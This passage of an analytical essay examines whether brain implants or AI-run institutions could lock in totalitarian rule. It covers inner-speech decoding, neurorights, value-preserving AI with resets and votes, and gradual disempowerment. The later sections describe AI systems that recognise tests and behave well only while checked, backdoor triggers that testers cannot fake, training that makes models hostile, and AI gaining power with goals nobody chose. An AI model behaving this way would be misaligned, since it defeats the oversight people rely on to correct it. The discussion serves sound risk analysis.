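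Global spread is the least certain factor. Rafferty considers conquest unlikely because of nuclear weapons, and thinks countries would most likely fall one at a time. A century is too short for that. Suppose ten democratic powers would all have to fall independently. Each would need about a 74% chance of falling for the chance of losing all ten to reach 5%. The 5% figure therefore makes sense only if a depression or a war could bring down many democracies together, or if one state came to dominate the rest.

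The fourth factor hardly matters. Rafferty himself says that a few free people in remote places could not rescue everyone else, and that BCIs would do little to help a world government find them.

By contrast, 90% is a very strong claim about permanence. For a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, its average risk of ending in any given year could be no more than about 1 in 9,500. For a million years, the limit is about 1 in 10 million. Implants might greatly reduce the risk of revolt, but they would not prevent an asteroid impact or a conflict between two nuclear-armed dictators. A ruler with a perfectly obedient population could also change his mind.

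*Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a post by an evolutionary psychologist, gives another reason to doubt that such a regime could last forever. A species that reproduces biologically keeps evolving, so the regime would have to prevent people from ever becoming better at resisting it. Because evolution takes many generations, this objection is stronger against a regime lasting millions of years than against one lasting centuries. A state that controlled people's brains might also control who had children, and so prevent that resistance from evolving.

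The result is sensitive to modest changes. Halving the first three factors in the lower estimate reduces it from 0.85% to 0.11%, about the same as Ord's 0.1% estimate for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the same period. Rafferty claims only moderate confidence that his figures are right to within a factor of ten.

Rafferty also compares his result with Caplan's 5% chance of a lasting world totalitarian government in the next thousand years. Spread evenly, that is 0.5% per century, so Rafferty concludes that even his lower figure would nearly double the risk. The comparison does not work. Caplan's 5% already took account of brain scanning, so it is not the risk in a world without BCIs. Caplan was also estimating the chance of one world government that lasts at least a thousand years, whereas Rafferty includes a world of several dictatorships but requires them to last until humanity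 ends. There is also no reason to think that Caplan's risk would be the same in every century.

### Shulman's replies

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied to Rafferty's post that AGI would probably arrive before effective mind-reading and mind control. Software can be tested millions of times a day, but a BCI has to work inside a living brain, where experiments are slow and dangerous. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, again expected little from BCIs before AGI. If so, the slow decline in the model would be largely irrelevant, because AGI would transform politics long before that decline had run its course. But Shulman also thinks that AGI could quickly develop advanced brain technologies, which makes his forecast less reassuring about BCIs themselves. A dictator with AGI might then get mind-reading sooner, though he might also need it less.

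Shulman's next objection is that a decoder trained on one person's brain might fail on another's. Complex thoughts depend on what each person has learned, so two people may represent the same idea, such as "the government", quite differently. The optic nerve, by contrast, carries signals from the eye in much the same way in everyone, so engineers can apply what they learn from one person to others.

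Studies of implanted patients give this some support. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, two people with electrodes in the same brain region silently said one of eight words while a computer tried to identify the word in real time. It was right 79% of the time for one person but only 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Small differences in electrode placement could explain part of the gap, and two people are too few to show how much brains vary in general.

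Better software may also reduce the problem. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* predicts that developers will train models on recordings from many patients and then adjust them to each new one, which could shorten calibration from hours to minutes. But this forecast concerns medical devices whose users want them to work. Calibration usually requires people to imagine particular words or movements when asked, and a prisoner could imagine something else.

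Shulman's third reply is that free societies could use the same tools to protect themselves. Soldiers might swear to defend the constitution while a BCI, open to public inspection, confirmed that they meant it. Such an army would be hard to use in a coup. In the model, this would reduce *a*. If democracies fell at a rate of 0.1% per century and dictatorships at 0.3%, the long-run share of democracies would be 75%, the same as with rates of 10% and 30%.

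But when both chances are this small, the world would take about 17,000 years to get halfway to the long-run share of 75%. If 45% of countries were democracies at the start, about 46% would be a thousand years later. Tools that stabilise every kind of government equally would mostly preserve whatever mix of governments existed when they arrived, so the number of free countries at that time would matter a great deal.

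Using mind-reading to check soldiers' oaths would also be dangerous, because a president could change the question from loyalty to the constitution to loyalty to himself, and the devices would already be in place. Democracies may have safer ways to become more durable. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that writers on the long-term future have paid too little attention to institutions and underestimated what the ordinary tools of liberal government can do. If that is right, *a* could fall without brain implants.

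Shulman points out that reliable mind-reading could make treaties easier to enforce. A leader might state, while a device checked her honesty, that her country had no secret weapons programme and was not covertly building AGI. He thinks the benefit could be enormous. Both sides would have to trust the same device, and officials could defeat it by hiding such projects from their leader. Still, the technology could make some catastrophes less likely.

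Shulman thinks Rafferty's 5% figure for global spread is too low, because a large state that led in AI or in settling space could outgrow all the others without conquering them. So not all of his objections lower the overall estimate, and they mostly shift the danger from brain implants to AI.

### What implants can read

The best evidence on reading thoughts comes from research meant to help people who cannot speak. Earlier devices decoded "attempted speech", in which a paralysed person tries to talk. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether similar implants could decode words that people only imagined saying. The four participants had lost clear speech, or all speech, because of a stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. All had tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, the part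 of the brain that controls movement.

Three participants silently said sentences that appeared on a screen. The researchers measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the sentence. The error rates were 14%, 24% and 33% with a vocabulary of 50 words. Two of the three also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and their error rates ranged from 26% to 54%. The best result with the larger vocabulary was about one mistake for every four words, and it came from a willing participant who had supplied up to an hour of practice data.

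Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. One participant memorised a series of three arrows, and the electrodes picked up signs of which directions she was remembering, probably because she was silently repeating "up, right, up". Two others counted coloured shapes on a screen. The numbers the computer decoded tended to rise as they counted, although nobody had told them to count in words.

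When participants thought freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the decoded sentences were mostly gibberish. The computer found more words than when participants were asked to clear their minds, so it was detecting something. But nobody could tell whether the occasional plausible phrase matched what the person had been thinking.

These results contradict a reassurance in *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, which describes decoders in the motor cortex as intercepting commands to the muscles but not private thought. Some inner speech evidently reaches the motor cortex, since a decoder that Kunz and colleagues trained only on attempted speech could still identify inner speech better than chance.

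They therefore tested two safeguards. The first was to train the decoder to distinguish attempted speech from inner speech and ignore the latter. The second was to keep the decoder off until the user imagined a password. Zimmer (2025) reports that the password was "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang" and that the computer recognised it with 98.75% accuracy in one participant. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes both methods as extremely effective at preventing accidental disclosure. However, both are software features, so a government that wrote its own software could leave them out.

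Police who could read the words in a person's thoughts would still not know what she believes, because she could silently recite a slogan she thinks is false. Preference falsification would move from speech into thought, where it would be far more tiring to keep up. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* cites an experiment in which researchers used a brain scanner, without any implant, to reconstruct the rough meaning of stories that people heard or imagined. Participants could spoil the results by deliberately thinking about something else.

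False alarms would be a problem here, as they are for software that tries to identify dissidents. If a decoder checked a thousand thoughts a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 as disloyal, a loyal citizen would trigger an alarm every ten days on average. The police could wait for repeated alarms, which would pick out real dissidents more reliably if the errors were random. But if the decoder kept misreading the same harmless thought, loyal citizens who often had that thought would trigger repeated alarms too.

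The nearest threat is probably that headsets could reveal whom a person recognizes, a narrower ability than reading opinions. Rafferty cites a 2018 study in which an ordinary consumer headset detected that people had seen a face before, even when they couldn't consciously remember it. An interrogator might use such a test to learn whether a prisoner knew a certain rebel. These readings are error-prone, but a police state that accepts false alarms might use them anyway.

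### What stimulation can do

Doctors have used electrical stimulation of the brain for decades. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin wires in the brain and connects them to a power source in the chest. Well over 150,000 people have received such implants, mostly for Parkinson's disease. Newer versions measure a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that is associated with symptoms, and automatically adjust the stimulation as that rhythm strengthens and weakens.

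Some experimental systems treat severe depression in a similar way. Doctors look for a pattern of brain activity that appears when one patient's symptoms are worst, and program the device to interrupt it. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* concludes that there are no practical obstacles to going from this sort of treatment to nudging people's moods for other purposes. That may be nearly true for crude effects on mood.

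Changing a mood is much easier than creating a belief, though, and a cheerful person can still want a different government. Rafferty's evidence that stimulation can condition behaviour includes two experiments in which researchers used light to activate genetically altered neurons in mice, which learned to prefer or avoid a particular place. Nobody has used a device to make a person loyal to a chosen leader, and nobody knows where in the brain it would have to act.

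Causing pain through a brain-computer interface requires far less precision than producing loyalty. A state that wanted to punish forbidden thoughts would mainly have trouble detecting them. If its decoder were often wrong, it would hurt people at random, and they could not learn which thoughts to avoid. Even if the decoder were usually right, people might learn to think about forbidden subjects in ways it did not recognise, and they could adapt again each time the state retrained it.

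Stimulation that only made everyone calm and content would not require mind-reading. It resembles the drugs on Caplan's list, and it is the version of Rafferty's idea that needs the fewest scientific advances. It might also be unnecessary, since East German officials seem to have got some of the same effect by letting people watch West German television.

A regime that relied on such devices would also have to trust software it could not fully understand. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, decoders can give wrong readings with high confidence when a patient is tired, changes medication or has worn electrodes, and systems that keep learning can drift away from the behaviour their makers tested. Such a fault harms one patient in a hospital, but in Rafferty's state a bad update could affect many people at once, disabling much of the workforce or making the police disloyal.

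### From 21 patients to a population

On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon removed a disc of bone from Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew fine threads into his motor cortex. Some of the threads later slipped out of place. Two years after the operation, Neuralink had 21 participants in trials across four countries, according to company announcements reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). No health authority had approved the device for general use at that point. Other companies and university teams have implanted similar devices in at least several dozen more people.

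These implants help people a great deal. Participants have moved a cursor about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and in July 2026 Neuralink showed one of them steering an electric wheelchair. But the implants read intended movements from a small patch of the brain. Musk said at the end of 2025 that Neuralink would start mass production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to *Elon Musk* in Becker's Hospital Review. In August 2026, *420亿估值背后* (钛媒体) still described the industry as in clinical research and early commercialisation.

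The number of operations alone would not rule out Rafferty's scenario. Implanting 20% of the population would take about 5.2 million operations in North Korea and 280 million in China. If each robot completed one operation an hour without stopping, finishing in ten years would take 60 robots in North Korea and 3,200 in China. A determined government could afford that many. It would also need staff, hospital beds and replacement parts, and it would have to suppress resistance by ordinary means until enough people had implants. A state that could force brain surgery on a fifth of its people would already have extraordinary control over them.

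A dictator might not need to implant so many people. If Caplan is right that the danger to a dictator comes from inside the party, implants in a few thousand ministers, generals and police chiefs would matter more than implants in millions of farmers. Surgeons could already perform that many operations. But no device can yet read an official's loyalty, and the dictator would have to impose the implants on the people he relies on to stay in power, who would have good reason to remove him before the operations began.

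People might also accept implants willingly, as they accepted smartphones. Rafferty describes how a series of medical or commercial improvements, each of which few would oppose, could leave most people with a device that a later government could misuse. People could then become dependent on their implants and unable to give them up before any dictator took power. One Neuralink participant already uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and removing an implant may require another operation. Patients can also lose support they rely on, as happened around 2020 when the American company Second Sight ran short of money and stopped supporting the retinal implants that had given more than 350 blind people some artificial vision.

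A BCI restores abilities that paralysed patients have lost, but healthy people have much less to gain because most can already type and talk. Few are likely to choose brain surgery unless an implant offers far more than a phone does. Headsets that need no surgery could spread more easily, but they pick up much weaker signals.

### Neurorights and their limits

Some scientists and lawyers want to protect the brain before brain-computer interfaces become common. In *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, Yuste, Goering and their colleagues (2017) called for protecting privacy, identity, agency and equality. Advocates now call such protections "neurorights".

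Chile went furthest, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect "brain activity and the information derived from it". Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that one of its headsets had recorded from the brain of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. The ruling showed that a citizen could enforce the right against a foreign company, but it did not test whether the right would restrain Chile's own police.

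In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They agreed that governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, but the recommendation is not binding.

The United States regulates implants mainly as medical devices. Colorado and California extended their consumer privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and in 2025 senators proposed that the Federal Trade Commission study what further rules were needed. The state laws restrict companies but mostly do not apply to government agencies.

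China promotes BCIs as an industry. In 2025 seven government bodies published a plan for major technical advances by 2027 and for internationally influential companies by 2030. Official ethics guidelines from 2024 call for informed consent in BCI research, but a party that controls the courts can set them aside. Both countries also see military uses for the technology, according to research that *Superintelligence, Superintimate* cites.

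Rafferty doubts that legal protections would last, because governments have often suspended rights in a crisis. He also thinks it would be hard to keep BCIs away from dictators. Countries can restrict the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, but BCIs require no comparably rare material, and anyone could reverse-engineer a consumer product. He suggests that rebels might use hacking or an electromagnetic pulse to shut down a dictator's implants. Such an attack could also injure the people with the implants, and a pulse would disable other electronics nearby.

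The design of the devices may provide more lasting protection than the law. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that implants decode brain signals themselves and transmit only the resulting commands, such as "move the cursor left". It also proposes that regulators restrict stimulation to a pre-approved range of voltages. If manufacturers built such limits into the hardware, a future dictator would have no archive of recorded thoughts, and he would have to replace everyone's implants surgically to get devices that could do what he wanted.

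These limits work only if nobody can remove them remotely. Patients need software updates to fix faults, and whoever can send an update may also be able to change what the implant records. The safest design would make some functions physically impossible, even if that ruled out improvements patients would like. Manufacturers have little commercial reason to build implants this way, so regulators would have to require it while few people have them.

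## Institutions run by AI systems

With capable enough AI, a government could replace its soldiers and clerks instead of trying to make them loyal with brain implants. Soldiers, police and officials have ended many governments by refusing orders, and machines in their jobs might never refuse. People could build such an institution deliberately, to keep a regime or a set of values in place. They could also drift into one by handing over one task after another because AI did each more cheaply. No state works this way yet, so the evidence for both routes is mostly argument.

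### How an institution could store its values

A constitution preserves the words of the people who wrote it but little of what they would have thought about a new problem. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would remove this limit. Founders could spend years discussing difficult cases with an AI system until it understood what they meant, and then store the system as a file. Centuries later, officials could run it and ask for a ruling. Founders could use such a system to preserve almost anything, such as regular elections, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for one religion.

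Digital files can last because computers can compare several copies and correct any that differ from the majority. If damage to each copy is independent, the chance that it alters most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. If the copies are on different continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard this part of their argument as solid.

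### Resets and majority votes

Perfect storage does not prevent value drift, because an AI system has to learn new facts to do its job. If its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, learning could change them. An institution could limit this drift by regularly resetting its AI staff to a version it had tested. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders and follow the majority.

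Suppose nine systems vote on whether an order fits the founders' values, and each has an independent 1% chance of having drifted. There are 126 ways to choose five systems out of nine, so the chance that exactly five have drifted is 126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴. Adding the much smaller chances for six to nine gives about a 1 in 80 million chance that a majority has drifted.

If all nine share one flaw, the vote gives no protection, because they all make the same mistake. The last column of this table adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a flaw.

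| Systems voting | Chance of a drifted majority, no shared flaw | Chance with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 99 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 9,100 |
| 9 | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 10,000 |

If the institution held one such vote a year and a single failure ended it, its median lifetime would be more than 50 million years without the shared flaw and about 7,000 years with it. Adding voters would not reduce the risk from the shared flaw.

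Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend voting as a safeguard only against drift that is effectively random, and they warn that large disturbances can affect many systems at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that correlated failures are less likely in systems built on humans than in those built on AI. Copies of one model have all had the same training, unlike human clerks, whose upbringings differ.

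Resetting the systems matters as much as having them vote. If each of the nine systems had a 1% chance of drifting every year and was never reset, each would have about a 39% chance of having drifted after fifty years, and the chance of a drifted majority would be about 26%. If all nine were reset before each yearly vote, the chance of a drifted majority in any of the fifty votes would be about 1 in 1.6 million, again assuming no shared flaw.

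To look for shared flaws, the institution could have less informed copies question better informed ones. If an argument always made its systems disagree with their earlier selves, the institution could forbid them to consider it. In an extreme case, it could stop all philosophy or even all technical progress. Such limits would leave the rulers themselves with fewer alternatives to consider. A Soviet official who read about life in the West might lose faith in his system and keep his doubts for decades. If an AI official read the same material, a reset would remove any doubts by the next morning.

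Resetting minds in this way could be a serious wrong if AI systems have experiences that matter morally. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise this problem but do not try to settle it, partly because an unscrupulous ruler would ignore it.

### What the argument assumes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that extremely stable institutions would be feasible, but leave open how likely anyone is to build them. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no alien civilisation. Their argument depends on two large assumptions.

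Alignment means that developers can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. Nobody knows how to ensure this for very capable systems, but a ruler who wanted to lock in his power would face an easier version of the problem. He would need AI only about as capable as humans, and could accept AI whose goals roughly matched his own. If he had already banned all competing AI, his systems could also be slow and expensive.

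The other is dominance. In their main scenario, the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, so Caplan's worry about freer and richer neighbours does not arise. It would then have to stop others from building comparable weapons or escaping into space to found a rival. If its staff were loyal, it might not need to control what ordinary people read, because their opinions could not threaten it.

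Watching everyone closely would be expensive at first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. Renting one such machine for each person would have cost about $88,000 per person a year, and the total for eight billion people would have been roughly seven times world output. They report that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the yearly cost would fall to about $2,400 per person after twenty years.

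Writers disagree about whether any country could become so dominant. Caplan thought that a breakthrough would spread before its owner could conquer the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI researchers to fit a century of technical progress into less than a decade, which would leave little time for others to catch up. In their toy example, an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²), so its growth rate keeps rising. A country one unit of time ahead on the same curve would have an economy e^(2*t* + 1) times as large as its rival's, or about 20 times at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2. If the economies instead grew at a constant rate, as e^*t*, the ratio would stay at about 2.7. The example assumes that the rival can't copy or steal the leader's technology, whereas Caplan expected the technology to spread.

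### How reliably AI systems follow their developers

Present AI systems fall far short of the loyalty this argument requires. In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave essentially none. An AI-run institution would have to prevent learning one task from changing how its AI systems behave on others. But Betley and colleagues deliberately trained the model on bad examples, and an institution that tested its AI systems would probably notice such a large change.

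A disloyal AI system might pass tests by recognising them and behaving well only while being checked. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that testers at least as capable as the tested system could spot the clues that revealed a test, and could also examine the system's internal calculations. They concede that some situations are impossible to fake. For example, a system could behave well until it saw the factors of a certain enormous number, which are easy to recognise but which no tester could calculate.

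An AI-run institution can also fail even if its AI systems are loyal, as Grokipedia did when it stopped handling corrections. A regime would not last long if its tax collection were as unreliable.

Such failures are a problem for would-be dictators, but they don't make everyone else safe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if developers kept building more powerful AI without solving alignment, AI systems with goals nobody had chosen would probably end up in power. Their rule could also be a lock-in, though no human ruler would benefit.

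### Loyal armies and self-chosen beliefs

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to governments that already exist. A dictator whose police force consisted of drones and robots that always obeyed would need far fewer human supporters. He could save a loyal model and keep replacing his staff with fresh copies of it. But these machines would also obey whoever took over the controls. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that enemies or insiders could seize an automated army through a cyberattack or a hidden instruction. The regime might then outlast its ruler, as in Rafferty's scenario of a plotter who takes over the implants.

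Lock-in could also come from an agreement between equals. Two countries might sign a treaty and program their automated armies to enforce it. This could prevent a war, since each side could trust the other's promise. But if the programming had no end date, the treaty could remain in force after both governments came to regret it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss technology that shapes human preferences. They imagine a religious believer who uses future neuroscience to make it much harder for herself to change her mind. She could also make sure she never wanted to reverse the change, and then do the same to her children. No government would have to force her. If a whole community did this, its beliefs could survive contact with any number of outsiders, because learning about an alternative would no longer make it attractive.

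No technology available today comes close to locking in a person's beliefs. In the British persuasion experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinion soon faded, though participants had not tried to preserve it. Parents already try to pass on their beliefs through schools and religious communities, but many of their children leave. A technology that locked in beliefs would have to remove that freedom to leave, which is a reason to decide, before it exists, whether parents may use it.

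### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose power to AI without a dictator taking it or anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states and companies have served human interests largely because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxes, soldiers and at least some consent. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, this need would shrink, and so would the pressure to treat people well.

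*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, people would first lose their jobs, then their role in business decisions. AI would produce a growing share of what people read and watch, and could exploit their weaknesses to influence them. The state could become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no working means of democratic participation.

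Each loss would make the others harder to reverse. People without wages pay little income tax and cannot threaten to strike, so a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has more reason to listen to those companies. It might then pass laws that speed up automation, and more people would lose their jobs. If AI wrote most of the news and entertainment, voters might come to see the change as normal or hear little about it. The models' output would also shape later models, as in the loop between users and language models described earlier.

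Competition could drive this process even if most people disliked it. Suppose one of two otherwise identical companies keeps its human managers and grows by 3% a year, while the other replaces them with AI systems and grows by 5%. The first company's share of their combined business would fall from 50% to 28% after fifty years and 13% after a hundred, even though neither company had changed its policy. A law could require both to keep human managers, but a country that passed it might lose business to countries that did not.

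Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government needs its citizens' money less. Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, though, and AI might reduce that need too.

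People might keep the legal right to stop the process long after they had lost the ability to do so safely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that human control requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. A minister might have the authority to switch off the AI systems that run hospitals and payments but no other way to keep patients alive or pay wages. A whole society's dependence on AI would be harder to escape than one person's reliance on an assistant, and it would entrench a set of rules even if no particular person or group stayed in power.

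### Policy myopia

Politics that follows public attention could weaken the offices meant to watch for slower dangers. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI systems designed to hold attention will fill politics with visible, upsetting events, and that governments will respond to those and neglect the slower dangers. Analysts who could have spotted them will leave or move to emergency work, so governments will delegate more decisions to AI systems. The values built into those systems will become outdated, but few people will still have the skill and standing to challenge them.

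Sahoo expresses the loss of skill in an equation:

*C* next year = *C* × (1 − *δD* − *α*)

*C* is people's capacity to question and change AI decisions, and *D* is the share of decisions they delegate. Sahoo sets *δ*, the yearly loss from delegating everything, at 8%, and *α*, the yearly loss from leaving skills unused, at 9%. The *α* loss applies only in years when people don't use their skills. If they delegated everything and never practised, capacity would fall by 17% a year, leaving about 16% of the original level after ten years.

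In Sahoo's simulations, capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, and standard remedies such as formal channels for challenging AI decisions only delay this. But the equation has no term for rebuilding skills, so capacity can never rise. The simulations therefore assume the decline and are not evidence for it. If training restored 10% of the original capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 59% of its original level, even with complete delegation and no practice.

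The figures also rest on doubtful evidence. Sahoo cites an article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* to support the rate at which unused skills fade. He also says US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion (86% of all federal spending) in 2007 to $92 billion (52%) in 2024. The percentages cannot be right, because the government spent more than $2.7 trillion in 2007.

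Sahoo's basic concern is still reasonable, since a successful prevention office has few visible results to show voters. He proposes requiring a supermajority to cut such offices' budgets, and reserving some major decisions for human deliberation even when AI would be faster. Both measures would waste some money and time, but they would keep people in practice, which matters most if the AI later makes a serious mistake.

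### Whether owners, voters and protesters could resist

People who lose their wages would not necessarily lose all economic power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that some people would still own capital, which could produce large incomes. Owners could tell their AI systems what to do, much as shareholders now direct companies whose daily work they barely understand. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, adds that governments could tax these corporations' assets and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. People would also still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

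These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power together, but they apply much more to some people than to others. The poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth. Most people would therefore depend on tax-funded benefits, which depend on politics. If owners kept control and voters did not, a small group of rich people would rule.

Voters have less direct control than the legal paper suggests. Even today, courts and property law might stop a majority from closing a particular data centre. Such limits long predate AI, but majorities still change policy over time. They might do so more effectively if everyone had a loyal AI adviser to read proposed laws and warn of their effects.

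Loyal AI advisers might still fail to solve problems that require everyone to act together. Suppose several countries are in an arms race and each has an excellent AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a treaty that human negotiators had missed, or each might conclude that its own country would be safer if it kept arming. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about whether better information makes cooperation easier, and nobody has good evidence on this.

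Jedlička objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the loss of power worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict. People might form movements, demand bans or refuse to use AI as soon as they expected to lose their place in society. Jedlička thinks this reaction could transform politics before the most advanced AI arrives.

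Such resistance could be effective if it came early, while employers still need workers who can strike and armies still consist of people who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the early losses will seem small and come with cheaper goods, so the largest protests may start after people have lost most of their leverage. Jedlička's objection makes gradual disempowerment less certain, but it does not show that resistance would succeed.

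### Karnofsky and Hanson on competition

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, partly because it could allow lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), however, he calls his discussion of lock-in underdeveloped and says he is far from confident in it. He expects technology to weaken many older causes of change, such as ageing and natural disasters, but is much less sure that it would end competition between societies. Even a government with complete control of its own territory could still be attacked by another.

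Karnofsky describes several ways competition could end. The first country to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead. The major powers might divide up space and agree not to attack one another, or defence might be much easier than attack. If none of these happened, military rivalry could continue indefinitely.

Lasting rivalry could make the long-run outcome predictable without any ruler choosing it. Karnofsky thinks it could fill the galaxy with digital beings that do little except work and compete for resources, because those that spent time on anything else would lose. He distinguishes this from a future that stays unpredictable, which people might have to protect deliberately.

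In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical that anyone will take control. He argues that being able to live forever would not give an AI system stable values or control of the world. Cities, companies and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change greatly. Software does not age either, but it stops working well over time. He thinks a takeover would require one AI system to become vastly more capable than everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely.

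*AGI and Lock-in* answers part of this, because its proposal relies on resets, tests and votes as well as long life. A reset could restore an AI system to its original opinions, which no city has ever been able to do with its officials. Hanson's point about software is harder to answer. Old programs usually fail because the world around them has changed, and an error-free copy does not help with that. An institution could avoid the problem by keeping the world the same, but any rivals would continue to improve and eventually overtake it. The design is therefore more convincing for an institution that already dominates the world than as an explanation of how one would come to do so.

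Hanson also thinks some proposed remedies are dangerous. MacAskill has suggested that humanity might delay irreversible decisions for centuries while it debates what makes a good future, under rules that stop any one country from becoming too powerful. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to enforce such rules could itself lock in its values, and would probably do so sooner than free competition would. But free competition could produce the joyless future that Karnofsky describes, so neither approach is clearly safe.

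### Using stability to protect liberal institutions

Some stability may be necessary to keep the future open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those its members endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. It might use the same AI techniques that could protect a dictator to enforce basic rights, protect elections and prevent coups, while leaving people free to replace the government and rewrite its policies.

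It is difficult to decide exactly what an AI system should protect. A system instructed to preserve democracy would have to judge whether a president who postponed an election during a war was defending democracy or destroying it. If people could easily overrule its judgement, a future dictator might do so too, but preventing this would make it harder for people to correct its mistakes. Holding elections would also offer little protection if the government could use AI to shape what voters wanted.

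In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill warned against locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future, because they probably contain errors that nobody can yet see. Rules with an end date reduce this danger. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited any amendment to that clause before then. Congress banned the trade as soon as the clause expired. If the clause had had no end date and an incorruptible AI had enforced it, the AI would still be protecting the slave trade today.
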